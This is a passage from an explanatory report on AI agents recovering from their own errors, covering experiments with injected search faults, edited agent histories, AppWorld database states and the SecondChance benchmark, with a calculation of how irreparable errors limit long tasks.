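The fall at the third search is weak evidence that agents need time to recover. All the cases in the last row come from MuSiQue, while the first two rows also include cases from HotpotQA, the other question set. Most of the wrong answers in the last row did not contain the false fact, which suggests derailment more than propagation. There was no control in which agents continued from unaltered results, so some failures may have been unrelated to the change.

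In a separate test on MuSiQue alone, Pothuru and colleagues used more obvious faults, such as empty or irrelevant search results. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered in 82%, 84% and 82% of cases at the three positions, so a late fault is not always harder to overcome. In the test with changed facts, the source documents remained correct, so an agent could recover by searching again, which would not have worked if the source had been wrong.

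### Repairing a text and undoing an action

After a silent recovery, the wrong step stays in the reasoning trace but does no harm. But if an agent has sent a payment to the wrong person, recognizing the mistake doesn't bring the money back. The agent still has to find a way to reverse the payment, if one exists, have permission to use it, and know what the situation was before the payment.

Repeating a step can also do more harm in an agent task than in a reasoning trace. A model that needlessly adds 42 and 14 again only uses a few extra tokens, but an agent that needlessly repeats a payment makes a new error.

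Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, separated the error in an agent's history from its effect in the world. In one experiment, an agent filled in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right entry for each square. The researchers took 319 unfinished runs in which the agent had made a wrong entry. They left that entry in the grid and changed only the history. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued the runs. The score was the share of the next few unfinished or wrong squares that ended up correct.

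| History given to the model | Correct squares |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50% |
| With a neutral note | 51% |
| With a note identifying the error and giving the right entry | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had made the right entry | 44% |

The rewritten history contained the right entry and no visible mistake, yet it led to worse results than leaving the mistake in view. One likely reason is that the square appeared finished, so the model didn't return to it. But the score also fell on other squares, which this does not explain. The comparison between the two kinds of edit is also imperfect, because the note appeared in the user's turn, and models often respond more readily to errors pointed out there.

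A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. After an agent changed an app's database, the researchers varied whether the history reported success or failure and whether the change was actually in the database. The table shows how often the two models then completed the whole task.

| Message in the history | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
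|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

Models did better when the message was true, whether it reported success or failure. A false report of failure could also cause new damage. In tasks where the agent had added a database entry, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure message, compared with 4% after a true success message. The failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may have contributed to the effect.

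Pakhomov and colleagues' results are consistent with the benefits of deleting errors in ALFWorld. The failed actions in ALFWorld had changed nothing, so a history without them still described the house correctly. Deleting the record of an action that did change something misleads the agent about what remains to be done.

#### How often agents undo their own kind of error

*SecondChance* covers errors that agents made themselves, rather than injected ones, and that had real effects in simulated environments. Each of its 129 starting points is an agent's attempt stopped just after an action that left something to repair, such as enabling roaming on the wrong phone line. Twelve models continued from these points with four levels of help. The table shows the share of runs in which the error was gone at the end, followed by the share in which the model also met every other requirement for a complete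 recovery.

| Help given | All models | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% / 2% | 21% / 16% |
| Told that an earlier action was wrong | 2% / 2% | 21% / 15% |
| Told which action was wrong | 2% / 2% | 27% / 16% |
| Given a repair plan | 11% / 5% | 43% / 27% |

Knowing where the error was hardly helped most models, whereas the word "Wait" often made Tsui's models correct a mistake in their own text. A complete recovery here requires finishing the whole task and, in some environments, telling the user about the mistake, so the low rates do not mean that agents are worse at noticing errors than models are at noticing false sums. The rates also include errors that may have no fix. Of the 129 errors, the researchers demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and could not tell for the other 57. Even with a plan, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from only 54% of the fixable errors it faced.

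An agent can also complete its task and still leave damage behind. In AppWorld, 40 of 84 successful runs left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. A recovery rate based on final success would count all 40 as recoveries, much as it counts silent recovery in a reasoning trace. An unused wrong line in a calculation does no harm, but a duplicate payment that isn't reversed leaves someone short of money even when the task succeeds.

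In one environment, 13 of the 84 runs that corrected the error with the help of a plan later undid the correction. In the toy model, this counts as a new error after a repair. The toy model has to be changed for errors that cannot be repaired, because for them *r* is zero however capable the agent is. The researchers examined 30 runs action by action and could establish exactly when repair became impossible for nine errors. In all nine cases, this happened when the agent took the wrong action.

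Even if only a small share of errors are irreparable, they limit how long a task an agent can reliably complete. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of an error, and one error in ten is irreparable. The chance of avoiding an irreparable error is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 90%, over 100 steps, but 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, over 1,000. Better repair cannot raise these figures, so the agent would have to make fewer irreparable errors.
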